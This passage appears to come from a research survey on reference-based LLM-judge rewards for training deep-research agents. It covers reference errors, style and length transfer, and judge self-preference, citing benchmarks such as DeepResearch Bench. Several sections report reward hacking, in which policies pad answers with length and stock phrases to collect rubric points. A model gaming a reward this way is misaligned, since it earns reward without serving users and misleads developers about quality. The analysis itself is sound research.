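| Unrelated to the question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

A wrong reference was much worse than no reference. It caused judges to reject correct responses, just as a reward for matching the reference penalizes a report that gives the right date when the reference gives the wrong one. An unrelated reference did not have this effect, presumably because the judges could tell it was irrelevant. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than whether a human wrote it, and the small gap between the first two rows supports this, but someone still has to check that the reference is correct.

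Another part of the study tests the errors that models make naturally, which may differ from planted ones. Each judge wrote its own reference and then picked the more correct of two responses. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own reference raised its agreement with the analysts from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions that it got wrong, its reference lowered the agreement from 0.30 to 0.16, whereas a human reference raised it to 0.83. Three of the other four judges also did worse with their own references on questions they got wrong, and the fourth stayed the same. Each drop is within or close to the margin of error, but no judge improved. A model-written reference therefore seems to help least on hard questions, which are the ones where a developer most needs it.

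Judges do not always follow a wrong reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in four question sets with false ones and told 13 judge models to grade against the reference they were given. For a question about goalkeepers, a plausible replacement was a rival goalkeeper, and an absurd one was a person with no link to football. Each judge graded one candidate that repeated the false answer and one that gave the true answer. A judge that followed its instructions would accept the false answer and reject the true one.

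The table shows how often five of the judges did so on SciQ, a set of science questions. When given the true references, the same judges followed them at least 91.7% of the time.

| Judge | Absurd false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% |

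A judge that follows its reference closely is a worry for a developer whose references contain mistakes, although Lee and colleagues count departures from the reference as failures. GPT-5 almost always graded by the false reference because that was its task, even though the researchers had kept only plausible replacements that all 13 judges, including GPT-5, had identified as incorrect. Reasoning also made Qwen-3-30B follow the false references more often. Newer judges may therefore carry more of a reference's errors into a matching reward than older ones do.

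A judge that rejected both candidates would score 50%, so a figure near 50% does not show that the judge sided with the truth half the time. The largest drops came where the candidate repeated the false reference, so GPT-4o probably often rejected the false answer without accepting the true one. In the 20-claim example, an item that no report can satisfy lowers every reward equally and does not affect the advantages, so rejecting both answers would help a matching reward somewhat. Llama-3.3-70B went further, since its figure of 36.2% implies that it accepted the true answer, against its instructions, in at least 27% of cases.

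The judges also resisted absurd references far more than plausible ones, and when Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong belief as the reference, the judge followed it as reliably as a true one. Neither result is reassuring for research reports, because a strong system's mistakes are nearly always plausible and a judge has no firm knowledge of details such as when a restaurant chain first sponsored a radio programme. Research reports are probably closer to the finance questions from Krumdick and colleagues, which the judges often couldn't answer themselves.

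Both experiments labelled the reference as the standard for grading. RACE labels the two texts "article 1" and "article 2", so its judge should be less likely to treat the reference as correct, and mistakes in the reference should affect the reward less. How much less is an open question, because a judge that can't tell which of two conflicting dates is correct still has to prefer one.

The best evidence on omissions comes from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026). Judges that saw only a list of accepted answers graded 624 responses to factual questions. They accepted a wrong response 5 times and rejected a correct one 66 times, mostly because the list was incomplete. For 26 responses that the list-based labels marked wrong but people found to be correct, judges with only the references gave an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges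 that also had facts from a web search gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78. In another example, the accepted answers were out of date, and the judge gave a correct response 0. An incomplete or outdated reference therefore makes a judge too strict far more often than too lenient, particularly towards answers that the reference's author did not think of or could not yet know.

### Do the errors average out?

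Random mistakes in the references largely cancel over a large training set if they are independent of one another. Suppose the mistakes in each reference shift the reward gap between a careful report and a careless one by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 1,000 questions, the average shift has a standard deviation of 0.05/√1000, or about 0.0016. This noise slows training but does not push the policy in any particular direction.

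If the faults favour the careless report by 0.01 on average, however, that 0.01 remains whether the developer uses 1,000 questions or 100,000. It is six times the size of the remaining noise in this example, and the ratio grows as the developer adds questions. Feng and colleagues similarly note that averaging several runs of a judge shrinks its random errors but not its consistent ones. They counted 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones, which is too uneven a split for the errors to cancel.

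They also show that where errors fall can matter more than how much error there is in total. They compared rules for setting a model's confidence in its answers, and in one group of questions a judge's errors led them to the wrong rule. When they shuffled the same errors at random among comparable answers, only 8.2% of the shuffles led to the wrong rule. The judge's original errors had this effect because they were correlated with the difference between the rules. Reference errors that are correlated with a difference between rollouts, such as which websites they rely on, would affect training in the same way.

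Errors within a single reference are also correlated. Zhan and colleagues traced how one unsupported claim led to others, and found that more than 57% of the errors that started such chains in the Gemini and OpenAI agents occurred in the first third of the research. The four false claims about Horn & Hardart could all follow from one misread page. A rollout that misreads the page the same way would then gain 0.20 in reward for one mistake.

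The strongest evidence that references err in a consistent direction concerns what they omit. Zhan and colleagues grouped each agent's retrieved passages by content, then compared large groups, where many passages made similar points, with small groups of similar relevance to the question. The agents left 83.6% of the small groups unused, compared with 74.4% of the large ones. All six systems left more of the small groups unused, by 6 to 12 percentage points. They also relied heavily on what they found early and used less of what they found later, even when the later material was more relevant. References from such systems will tend to omit evidence that appears in only one or two places, whatever the subject. Using references from several systems would not fill the gap if they all share the tendency.

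Errors in references can bias the reward in the same direction even when the facts are unrelated. If a wrong radio date in one reference and a wrong factory output in another both come from pages that copy each other, a reward for matching the references favours rollouts that trust such pages on both questions. The errors don't cancel out across questions, because the reward never penalises a rollout for an error it shares with the reference. Facts missing from the references add to the bias, because a rollout that finds a fact in an archive that nobody else has reported earns nothing for it and may lose credit for contradicting the copied version.

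## Does the policy learn the reference's length and style?

The policy can drift towards the reference's style even if the reference is never in its input, because the judge may give higher scores to reports that look like the reference. Nobody appears to have measured how much this happens in a research agent. It is hard to measure because length, headings and tables also affect judges' scores when there is no reference, which can push the policy's style in the same direction.

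### Two ways for style to enter the reward

Suppose the Horn & Hardart reference is 4,000 words long and has twelve headings and a table of dates. A judge biased towards long, heavily structured reports gives the reference and any rollout the same credit for these features. This bias would push the policy towards length and headings even if the reference were short and plain. (The judge may also favour the style of its own model family, which is a separate bias.) The style comes from the anchor only if the judge instead treats the reference as the standard for what such a report should look like, and marks down a rollout for being half as long or for lacking a table.

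Let q be the quality of a report's content, L its length in thousands of words, and L_ref the length of the reference. A judge that rewards length gives a score of q + aL, where a is the points earned per extra thousand words. A judge that treats the reference's length as the standard gives q − b|L − L_ref|, which is highest when the two lengths match. The table shows the advantages three reports with equally good content would get.

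| Length of the report | Judge likes length | Standard is a 4,000-word reference | Standard is a 6,000-word reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | −1.22 | −0.71 | −1.22 |
| 4,000 words | 0 | +1.41 | 0 |
| 6,000 words | +1.22 | −0.71 | +1.22 |

The values of a and b don't matter here, because group normalisation divides them out.

The two judges favour different reports when the reference is 4,000 words long, but they produce identical updates when it is 6,000 words long, which no rollout exceeds. So while reports are still shorter than the reference, a developer who sees them getting longer during training can't tell which kind of judge is responsible. If they keep growing well past the reference, the judge's own preference is probably part of the cause. Levelling off near the reference may mean that it is acting as the standard, but a limit on output length would have the same effect.

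Pairwise comparison makes it harder to separate the effect of the reference's length from the effect of the judge's bias toward longer reports. If the judge has this bias and the reference is long, a rollout with equally good content has to be longer than the reference to win. With a shorter reference and the same judge, rollouts would start winning at a shorter length.

### How the criteria let style in

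*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which uses RACE to score research agents, defines comprehensiveness as "breadth and relevance of information coverage" and readability as "structural clarity and linguistic fluency". Readers want both. But longer reports tend to cover more, and headings and tables are the most visible signs of structure, so a judge can reward length and formatting without checking whether the extra material matters or the headings help.

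The same criteria can also lead the judge to treat the reference as a standard. If the reference has a section on the architecture of the automats and the rollout does not, the judge will probably call the rollout less complete, even though the user asked about radio, films and the company's decline.

Length could affect scores even more on DeepConsult. According to *FS-Researcher* (2026), the benchmark's judge compares reports on instruction-following, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality, so two of the four criteria reward coverage. The benchmark randomises the order of the two reports, which reduces position bias but doesn't control for length.

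RACE's judge isn't given the citations, so it can't score a report higher for having many of them. But MindDR's reward has a separate term that compares a report's citation count with the reference's. This is the clearest case in research-agent training of a reward that uses the reference's form as a standard, although the reference's count is only a minimum, so a report with far more citations isn't penalised.

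Under a matching reward, reports can get longer even if the judge has no stylistic preference, because each extra paragraph is another chance to satisfy a rubric item and a simple rubric doesn't penalise irrelevant material. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) shows this effect on a much smaller task, recognising emotions. The reward depended on matching the emotion words in a reference list, and the model learned to produce long outputs full of emotion words. The researchers tried several penalties to stop this. One treats the reference's length as an upper limit. It leaves the reward unchanged if the model gives no more words than the reference, and otherwise multiplies it by 1/(n − m + 1), where n is the number of words from the model and m the number in the reference. A model that gave eight words against a reference of five would keep a quarter of its reward.

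### Reports that get longer without a reference

*O-Researcher* is a useful comparison because its judge apparently had no reference. Its reward was

R = 0.6 R_base + 0.2 R_tool + 0.2 R_format.

R_base averages the judge's scores on the four dimensions that RACE also uses. R_tool rewards the agent for using search, and R_format checks that the output has the required tags. The developers observed "a steady increase in average response length" during training, which a reference's length can't explain. They took the increase as a sign of more detailed reports but give no figures for it.

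A judge's bias toward length would explain the trend, but so would the rest of the reward. R_tool rises from 0 to 1 as the number of searches or page visits, whichever is lower, goes from two to eight. The agent was therefore rewarded for collecting more evidence, which gave it more to write about. Its style also had earlier sources, since the developers had first trained the model to imitate more than 3,500 examples of research by other models, and their prompt required an introduction, body, conclusion and reference list, with a citation for every key fact.

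On DeepResearch Bench, the reinforcement learning stage raised the model's comprehensiveness score from 44.41 to 47.32 but its readability score only from 46.76 to 47.58. This is consistent with the longer reports covering more without becoming much easier to read. But the benchmark's judge scores the same four dimensions and might share the bias toward length, so the scores don't show that readers wanted the extra coverage.

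Answers also get longer in training that doesn't involve research agents. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Across 500 prompts at eight points in training, longer answers satisfied more of the rubric items that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with items that require something to be absent. This is a correlation, as the paper acknowledges, but it fits the idea that adding text is a way to collect rubric points.

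The choice of judge may have little effect on how long answers become. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), answers to legal questions started at about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) and answers to finance questions at about 2,400, and both grew to about 4,900 with every judge model used in that training. The researchers could not tell how much of the growth was padding rather than useful detail. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers grew quickly without a length penalty, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the policy gained reward without doing the task better. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. Growing length is therefore weak evidence that a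 policy is imitating its anchor.

### Rewarding overlap with the reference

The best evidence that a reference's form can transfer through reinforcement learning comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, who trained models to follow general instructions, most of them writing tasks. Their reward was BLEU, a formula from machine translation that measures how many of a text's words and short phrases also occur in a reference. In simplified form,

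BLEU = BP × (average precision),

where precision is the share of the answer's phrases, from one to four words long, that match the reference, and the average is a geometric mean. BP is a penalty for short answers. It equals exp(1 − r/c) when the answer's length c is no greater than the reference's length r, and 1 otherwise.

This reward peaks near the reference's length. With a 400-word reference, a penalty for short answers reduces a 200-word answer's score to 37% of what it would otherwise be. An 800-word answer avoids the penalty, but at most half of its words can match the reference, so its precision falls. The reward also depends on both form and content. In one example, the user asked for the world's population in 2000 in English and Ukrainian. The better answer scored higher partly because it had the correct figure of 6.1 billion and partly because it labelled the two languages, as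 the reference did.

Chang and colleagues trained three base models on the same 5,000 instructions in three ways: direct imitation of the references, GRPO with BLEU as the reward, and GRPO with a reward model that scored answers without a reference. The instructions came from a larger pool in which people wrote just under half of the references and models wrote the rest. The table shows how many of the trained models' answers used Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and italics.

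| Base model | Imitation of references | Overlap reward | Reward model without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 71.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.8% | 70.9% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4% | 62.1% | 90.9% |

With the same algorithm and instructions, models trained with the overlap reward used less formatting than those trained with the reward model in all three cases, and were closer in this respect to the models that had imitated the references. This suggests that some of the references' form transferred. But the study doesn't report how often the references used Markdown, so we can't tell how closely the trained models matched them. Length showed no consistent pattern. The overlap reward led to longer answers than the reward model for both Qwen models (686 against 554 tokens for the larger one) but shorter answers for Llama (578 against 764).

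The study also found a habit that did not come from the references. After training on overlap, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1%, although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. With the reward model, the most common opening was "Sure!". Both openings were rare in the base models and remained rare in Llama after training. Chang and colleagues think that reinforcement learning amplified a tendency left over from Qwen's original training. A research agent could develop stock phrases in the same way, and a developer who didn't check the references might assume the phrases came from them.

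In a further experiment, the researchers trained the larger Qwen model on references from five systems. The trained model's average benchmark score was between 41.2 and 42.9 with four of them, but only 34.6 with Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, compared with 300 to 400 for three of the others, while the policy could write at most 512 tokens during training. Even an answer of the maximum length would have kept only 73% of its score against an average Gemini reference, which may have contributed to the poor result. The experiment comes close to a test of style, but the references also differed in content and quality, and benchmark scores don't measure how closely the policy's style followed each system's.

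Overlap is also a much more literal reward than research agents normally get. A judge that compares the reports' meaning can give full marks to a report that shares hardly any phrases with the reference. Style would probably transfer less under RACE than under BLEU, but we can't determine how much less from the Markdown figures.

### Testing with rewritten references

A developer could separate the two causes by training one policy with the original references and another with references rewritten in a different style but with the same claims and sources. For the Horn & Hardart question, the rewritten version might have four headings instead of twelve and use paragraphs where the original has bullet points. Both policies would start from the same model and train on the same questions with the same judge. The developer would then count headings, bullet points and similar features in each policy's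 reports on new questions.

If f₁ and f₂ are the average numbers of headings in the two policies' reports, and r₁ and r₂ the averages in the two sets of references, the share of the difference that transfers is

T = (f₁ − f₂) / (r₁ − r₂).

Suppose the two sets of references average 12 and 4 headings, and the policies trained with them average 11 and 9. Then T is (11 − 9)/(12 − 4) = 0.25, so a quarter of the difference has transferred. T would be 0 if none of it had transferred and 1 if all of it had. A third policy, trained with a judge that sees no reference, would help explain the remaining headings. If its reports average 10 headings, most of the headings in the other policies' reports probably come from the judge's preferences or the policy's earlier training.

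Someone has to check that both versions of the reference make the same claims, because a rewrite that loses facts would change the content too. Length is the hardest feature to test, because it is difficult to halve a report without removing anything a reader might want. The developer should use graded scores, because under the pairwise rule a shorter reference can change the policy's length through the judge's preferences alone. The developer should also do several runs per version, since a habit like "Certainly!" could spread more in one run than in another by chance.

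The chosen features must also vary among the rollouts before training starts. The policy can learn to use fewer headings only if some of its rollouts already have fewer and get a higher reward for it. A feature of the reference that appears in no rollout, such as a timeline down the side of the page, cannot transfer.

As a first step that needs no training, the developer could have the judge score each existing rollout twice, once beside the original reference and once beside the rewritten one. If the rollouts rank the same both times, apart from ordinary noise in the judge's scores, the references' style has little influence on the update, at least at the start of training. If plainer rollouts move up when the reference is plain, the judge is using the reference's form as a standard. Du and colleagues paid an average of $0.13 per query with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. At that price, scoring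 eight rollouts on each of 100 questions against both versions would cost about $208.

### When a habit becomes a fault

Some of the reference's style is worth learning. A 4,000-word history of a restaurant chain needs headings, and the stronger model that wrote the reference probably organises such a report better than the policy does. Developers may choose a reference partly for its structure, and then they want the policy to learn it.

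People also like longer answers to some extent. Chang and colleagues found that always picking the longer of two chatbot answers matches human preferences 65.1% of the time. In *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long answers, the preferred answers averaged 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741. Huang and colleagues argue that this need not be a bias, because detail matters in long texts and longer answers often contain more useful information.

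Their own figures give some reason for doubt. On four of the five types of task, language models chose the preferred answers, which were on average between 33% and 56% longer than the rejected ones. On the fifth, mathematical reasoning, the preferred answers were the correct ones, and they were only 5% longer. The gap doesn't prove that the judges were biased, because detail is less useful in mathematics than in a report, and the preferred answers on the other tasks often came from stronger models. But it means we can't use the benchmark to work out how much of the extra length people would have wanted.

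A habit becomes a fault when the policy earns reward for it whether or not it helps the reader. A developer can test for this by editing the habit out of some finished reports. If the judge's scores fall but readers find the reports just as useful, the judge was rewarding form alone. In an extreme case from general writing, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025, *LongWriter-Zero*) trained a model without reference texts and rewarded it for reaching a target length. They had to penalise repetition because models can easily reach such a target with nearly identical paragraphs. Citations can become padding too. An example report from O-Researcher, on methods of AI alignment, lists 23 references, but two works appear twice each, so a reward based on the number of entries would include both duplicates.

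Extra length can also make a report less reliable, even when the accuracy rate stays the same. If 5% of a policy's claims are false, a report with 40 claims contains two false ones on average, and a report with 100 claims contains five. A reader who needed only the first 40 claims then has three more errors to catch.

The policy may also learn to use the same structure for every question, even where it doesn't fit. Wu and colleagues criticise model-written training texts for being "structurally monotonous", and references from a single system could have the same problem. An executive summary, a comparison table and a list of recommendations may suit an investment report. But if most references have them and the judge treats the references as the standard, the policy may learn to put them in a cultural history of Horn & Hardart as well.

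## What happens when the judge and the reference come from the same model family?

Language-model judges often overrate their own text (self-preference), and some also overrate text from related models (family preference). A judge may therefore overrate a reference from its own family. This does little harm when training uses a graded score and group normalisation, because every rollout's reward falls by nearly the same amount. The greater risk is that the judge overrates the rollouts that read most like its family's text, because the policy then learns to write that way.

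### When the judge overrates the reference

Suppose the Horn & Hardart reference deserves a total of 8, but a judge from the same model family gives it 8.5. The table shows how this changes the RACE scores of Report A, which has a total of 7, and Report B, which has a total of 8.

| | Reference at 8 | Reference at 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Report A | 0.467 | 0.452 |
| Report B | 0.500 | 0.485 |
| Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 |

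Both reports lose about 0.015, and the gap between them barely changes. The advantages barely change either. For the earlier group of four rollouts with totals of 6, 7, 8 and 9, they are the same to two decimal places whether the reference scores 8 or 8.5.

Under the pairwise rule, the extra half point matters more. Suppose four rollouts have totals of 7.0, 7.8, 8.2 and 8.4. Two lose and two win against a reference at 8, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. If the reference is at 8.5, all four lose, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. A higher reference score can also help. If the totals were 8.2, 8.4, 8.7 and 9.0, every rollout would beat a reference at 8, and raising it to 8.5 would separate the two best from the rest.

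### When the judge overrates some of the rollouts

Let qᵢ be the total that rollout i deserves, sᵢ how much it reads like the judge's family (from 0 to 1), and h the number of points the judge adds for a full resemblance. The judge gives the rollout qᵢ + h·sᵢ. If the reward is this total, the bonus works like the errors from a faulty reference. It changes the numerator of the advantage by h(sᵢ − mean of s), so resemblance shared by all the rollouts drops out. If the policy and the judge are both Qwen models, the judge may overrate all eight rollouts, but if it overrates them equally, the update doesn't change. Suppose h is 0.3, one rollout deserves 7.6 and has no resemblance, and another deserves 7.4 and has a full resemblance. The judge gives them 7.6 and 7.7, so the update favours the worse report.

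Published measurements of family preference are hard to apply to training because they compare texts from different models. The rollouts in a group all come from one policy, so they probably differ much less in how closely they resemble the judge family's writing. But a small difference can decide the ranking when the rollouts are about equally good, and the effect can build up over hundreds of updates.

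The resemblance may lie partly in how predictable the judge finds the wording. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each judge could predict the words of each response. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability per token to text from its own family as to text from other families. Accounting for this difference shrank the link between shared family and preference by 61%. The paper doesn't claim that predictability causes the preference, since a judge may find good writing easier to predict. But if it does, a policy from any family could earn extra reward by choosing wording that the judge finds predictable.

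Earlier training can also create a resemblance. If the policy first learned by imitating a stronger system's reports, some of its rollouts may keep more of that system's habits than others. If the judge comes from the same family as that system, the update can reinforce those habits. Awuni and colleagues point to a related problem, preference leakage, in which the source of a model's synthetic training data overlaps with its evaluator (Dawei Li, Renliang Sun and colleagues, 2026).

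A judge may also fail to notice mistakes made by models in its own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026) gives an example from image captioning. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture, then gave its own caption the maximum score. Most of the other judges gave that caption less than their usual score. Similarly, a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the Horn & Hardart reference may have learned the same wrong date for the first radio programme, and would then favour rollouts that repeat it.

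### Is it bias, or is the family's text better?

A GPT judge that scores GPT text highest may be right, because that text may be the best. To measure bias, researchers need an estimate of quality that doesn't depend on the judge.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores. Nine models answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and summarisation tasks, which gave 5,364 responses. Three trained annotators scored every response on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the same nine models then acted as judges. In simplified form, the researchers fitted the equation

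judge's score = a + b × human score + g (if the judge wrote the text) + f (if a related model wrote it).

The terms a and b allow for judges that are more lenient than people or less sensitive to quality. The term g measures self-preference, and f measures family preference. In one of the paper's illustrations, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25. If people score two responses at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the other model's response and 0.65 to its own.

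GPT and Claude judges gave related models higher scores than the human scores justified, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B even underrated its own text. The effects were small in absolute terms, but the top scores were so close that the measured self-preference was about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On RACE's ten-point scale, that would be about 0.2. The results hardly changed when the researchers controlled for length or replaced the human scores with scores from judges in other families. The results still depend on the human scores being a fair measure of quality, and if a judge likes a style more than people do, the method may count that as self-preference.

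Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's text. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. A different model from the judge's family wrote that family's answers, so no judge evaluated its own text. A win earned a family 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. If a judge chose different winners in the two orders, each family received 0.5.

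The researchers compared the support a family got from its own judge with the support it got from the other three judges. The naive measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, which makes a strong family look biased and can hide the bias of a weak one. The naive figures for Llama and Gemma in the table are derived from the published averages.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Naive bias | Corrected bias |
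|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |

Qwen looks by far the most biased on the naive measure and Yi looks unbiased, but they have the same bias after the correction. The average bias across the four families is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Adding human quality ratings on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the effect.

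The true preference may be larger, because the judges switched their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and those pairs contribute nothing to the average. Among the pairs where the judge was consistent, the bias was 21.1 points. But these pairs are a selected group with a different mix of judges, so the researchers don't treat that figure as a better estimate.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of apparent bias that disappears. It used the consensus of three other models to estimate quality. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time, while the Llama judge preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The consensus favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that measure Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. However, the consensus matched human choices on only 74 of 100 test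 cases.

Self-preference was much stronger in small models. The smallest Qwen2.5 judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the consensus did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. In the study from Awuni and colleagues, however, family preference was stronger with large judges, at 6.7 points compared with 4.6 for small ones. The two results may differ because small judges are especially poor at judging their own answers, or because they change their choice more often when the order of the answers changes, which lowers the measure of family preference.

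Chen and colleagues also had another model rewrite both sets of answers in the same lively style, with little change to their content. Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Part of the preference therefore depends on style, which a policy could learn because style can differ between its rollouts.

These studies mainly used short texts and models from 2024 or earlier, and none trained a policy on the judges' scores. Their results suggest that many judges probably favor their own model family somewhat, but we can't tell from them how large this preference is in current judges that read research reports.

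### Does a reference in the prompt reduce the preference?

A reference gives the judge an external standard to compare a text with, which might reduce its preference for text from its own model family. Koyama and colleagues tested this on image captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images and then scored all the captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores.

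The researchers put all the judges' scores on a common scale. They then measured, in standard deviations, how far each model's rating of its own captions was above the average rating from all twelve models. The table shows five of the twelve.

| Judge | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
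| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |

References reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the original judge in RACE. The self-preference scores are relative, so they depend on which other judges are included. When the researchers left out one judge that gave low ratings to Qwen2.5-VL's captions, Qwen's score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. The study also used one-sentence captions and references written by people, so its results may not carry over to research reports with model-written references. Still, it gives no reason to assume that a reference will remove the bias.

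Self-preference was rare when the reference was a short, definite answer. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions about a text and then judge the answers with the correct one in view. They counted how often a model accepted its own answer when all six other judges rejected it. For three of the models, this happened in 0.14% to 0.63% of the cases that needed a judge, and for Llama 3.1 8B, in 5.77%. Preference for related models was weaker still. The measure is strict, and when the researchers allowed one other judge to agree, the figures rose to between 0.34% and 2.06% for the three models and 12.04% for Llama.

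Family preference may therefore affect a matching reward less when its rubric items name specific facts, such as the number of Horn & Hardart restaurants. An item such as "explains convincingly why the chain declined" leaves more to the judge. However, Awuni and colleagues note that Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found same-family preference in rubric-based evaluation too.

### DeepResearch Bench and its judges

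The references and the first judge in DeepResearch Bench both came from the Gemini 2.5 Pro generation. This matters more on a leaderboard than within a group of rollouts, because a leaderboard compares systems from different families. If the judge overrates Gemini text, it scores both the reference and the report from Gemini's own agent too high, while every other agent's report is compared with an overrated reference without being overrated itself.

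In the original results, Gemini's agent led OpenAI's by 1.90 points. Suppose the judge gave the references an average total of 8.5, including a 0.2 bonus for Gemini text. By a rough calculation, that bonus would explain about a third of the lead, and a 0.5 bonus would explain most of it. This calculation isn't evidence that a bonus existed, but a plausible one would be large enough to affect close rankings.

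Du and colleagues tested four judges against the human experts, using the same Gemini references each time.

| Judge | Agreement on pairs | Rank correlation within a task | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.33% | 0.59 | $0.13 |
| o4-mini | 70.89% | 0.59 | $0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.78% | 0.64 | $0.47 |
| o3 | 68.11% | 0.52 | $0.37 |

The first three are practically tied, differing by only one or two of the 300 pairs. Gemini's family preference, if it had one, evidently didn't make it a worse judge than the others. But the test isn't very sensitive to such a preference, because if the experts also thought Gemini's reports were the best, favoring them would rarely make the judge disagree with the experts. Claude had the highest rank correlation within a task, though 37 tasks are too few to conclude much from the difference.

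By September 2026, the benchmark's official judge was GPT-5.5, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), which describes a research system from the Chinese company Meituan. The references were still the Gemini reports from April 2025. The LongCat report compares Meituan's system with three commercial agents on several benchmarks, one of which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge.

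| System | DeepResearch Bench (GPT-5.5) | DeepResearch Bench II (GPT-5.5) | ResearchRubrics (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |
| ChatGPT | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Claude | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| Gemini | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |

OpenAI's agent trailed Google's by 1.90 points under a Gemini judge, but later led it by 4.74 points under an OpenAI judge. Family preference could explain the reversal, but the agents had also changed. OpenAI's agent now ran on GPT-5.6 Sol at a high reasoning setting, while Google's ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The new judge also came from a later generation than the old one, so it may have been better at the task.

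The other two benchmarks give some evidence that family preference isn't the main explanation. Gemini's agent also came last on ResearchRubrics, where a Gemini model was the judge, and GPT-5.5 placed Claude's agent above ChatGPT's on DeepResearch Bench II. But these benchmarks have different questions and scoring methods, so they can't rule out a bias of a few points. A clean test would have both judges score the same saved reports against the same references, then compare the differences between their scores with human ratings. If OpenAI's reports gained on the others under GPT-5.5, and human raters didn't share that preference, family preference would be the likely cause.

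The change of judge also makes scores above 50 harder to interpret. If Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated the references and GPT-5.5 did not, every system from another family would gain about a point without writing better reports.

### Passing the dependence on to reward models

A developer who avoids RACE in training by using a separate reward model might still choose that model with a test that depends on RACE. *DeepResearch RewardBench* partly depends on it. For tasks from DeepResearch Bench, Liu and colleagues took their preference labels from RACE with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, so the preferred report is the one a Gemini judge scored higher relative to a Gemini reference. The other tasks come from ResearcherBench, where OpenAI's o3-mini scored the reports against rubrics written by experts.

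PhD holders and PhD students checked the results and removed cases where they completely disagreed with the label. This should catch gross errors, but it probably leaves many close cases, where family preference is most likely to determine the label.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same family as the judge that produced many of the labels, was the most accurate at picking the best of three reports (91.30%, compared with 84.78% for the next best). But its accuracy on pairs was 81.87%, below GPT-4.1's 91.87%, and it ordered sets of four correctly only 31.25% of the time, compared with 60.61% for one Qwen3 model. If related judges have an advantage on this benchmark, it isn't consistent. A developer who picks the highest-scoring judge is still partly selecting for agreement with RACE.

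### Judges from other families and panels

A judge from a different family than the reference has less reason to overrate the reference and may be more likely to notice its mistakes. Noticing mistakes matters more in training, because the effect of overrating the reference largely cancels out under a graded score. But replacing a Gemini judge with a GPT judge may just make the policy drift towards GPT's style instead of Gemini's.

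There is little evidence from training, and it comes from general writing. Lei and colleagues' models reached an average benchmark score of 84.49 with Qwen-Plus as the judge and 84.30 with DeepSeek-V3. The choice of judge made little difference to the average score, though that score wouldn't show a change in style.

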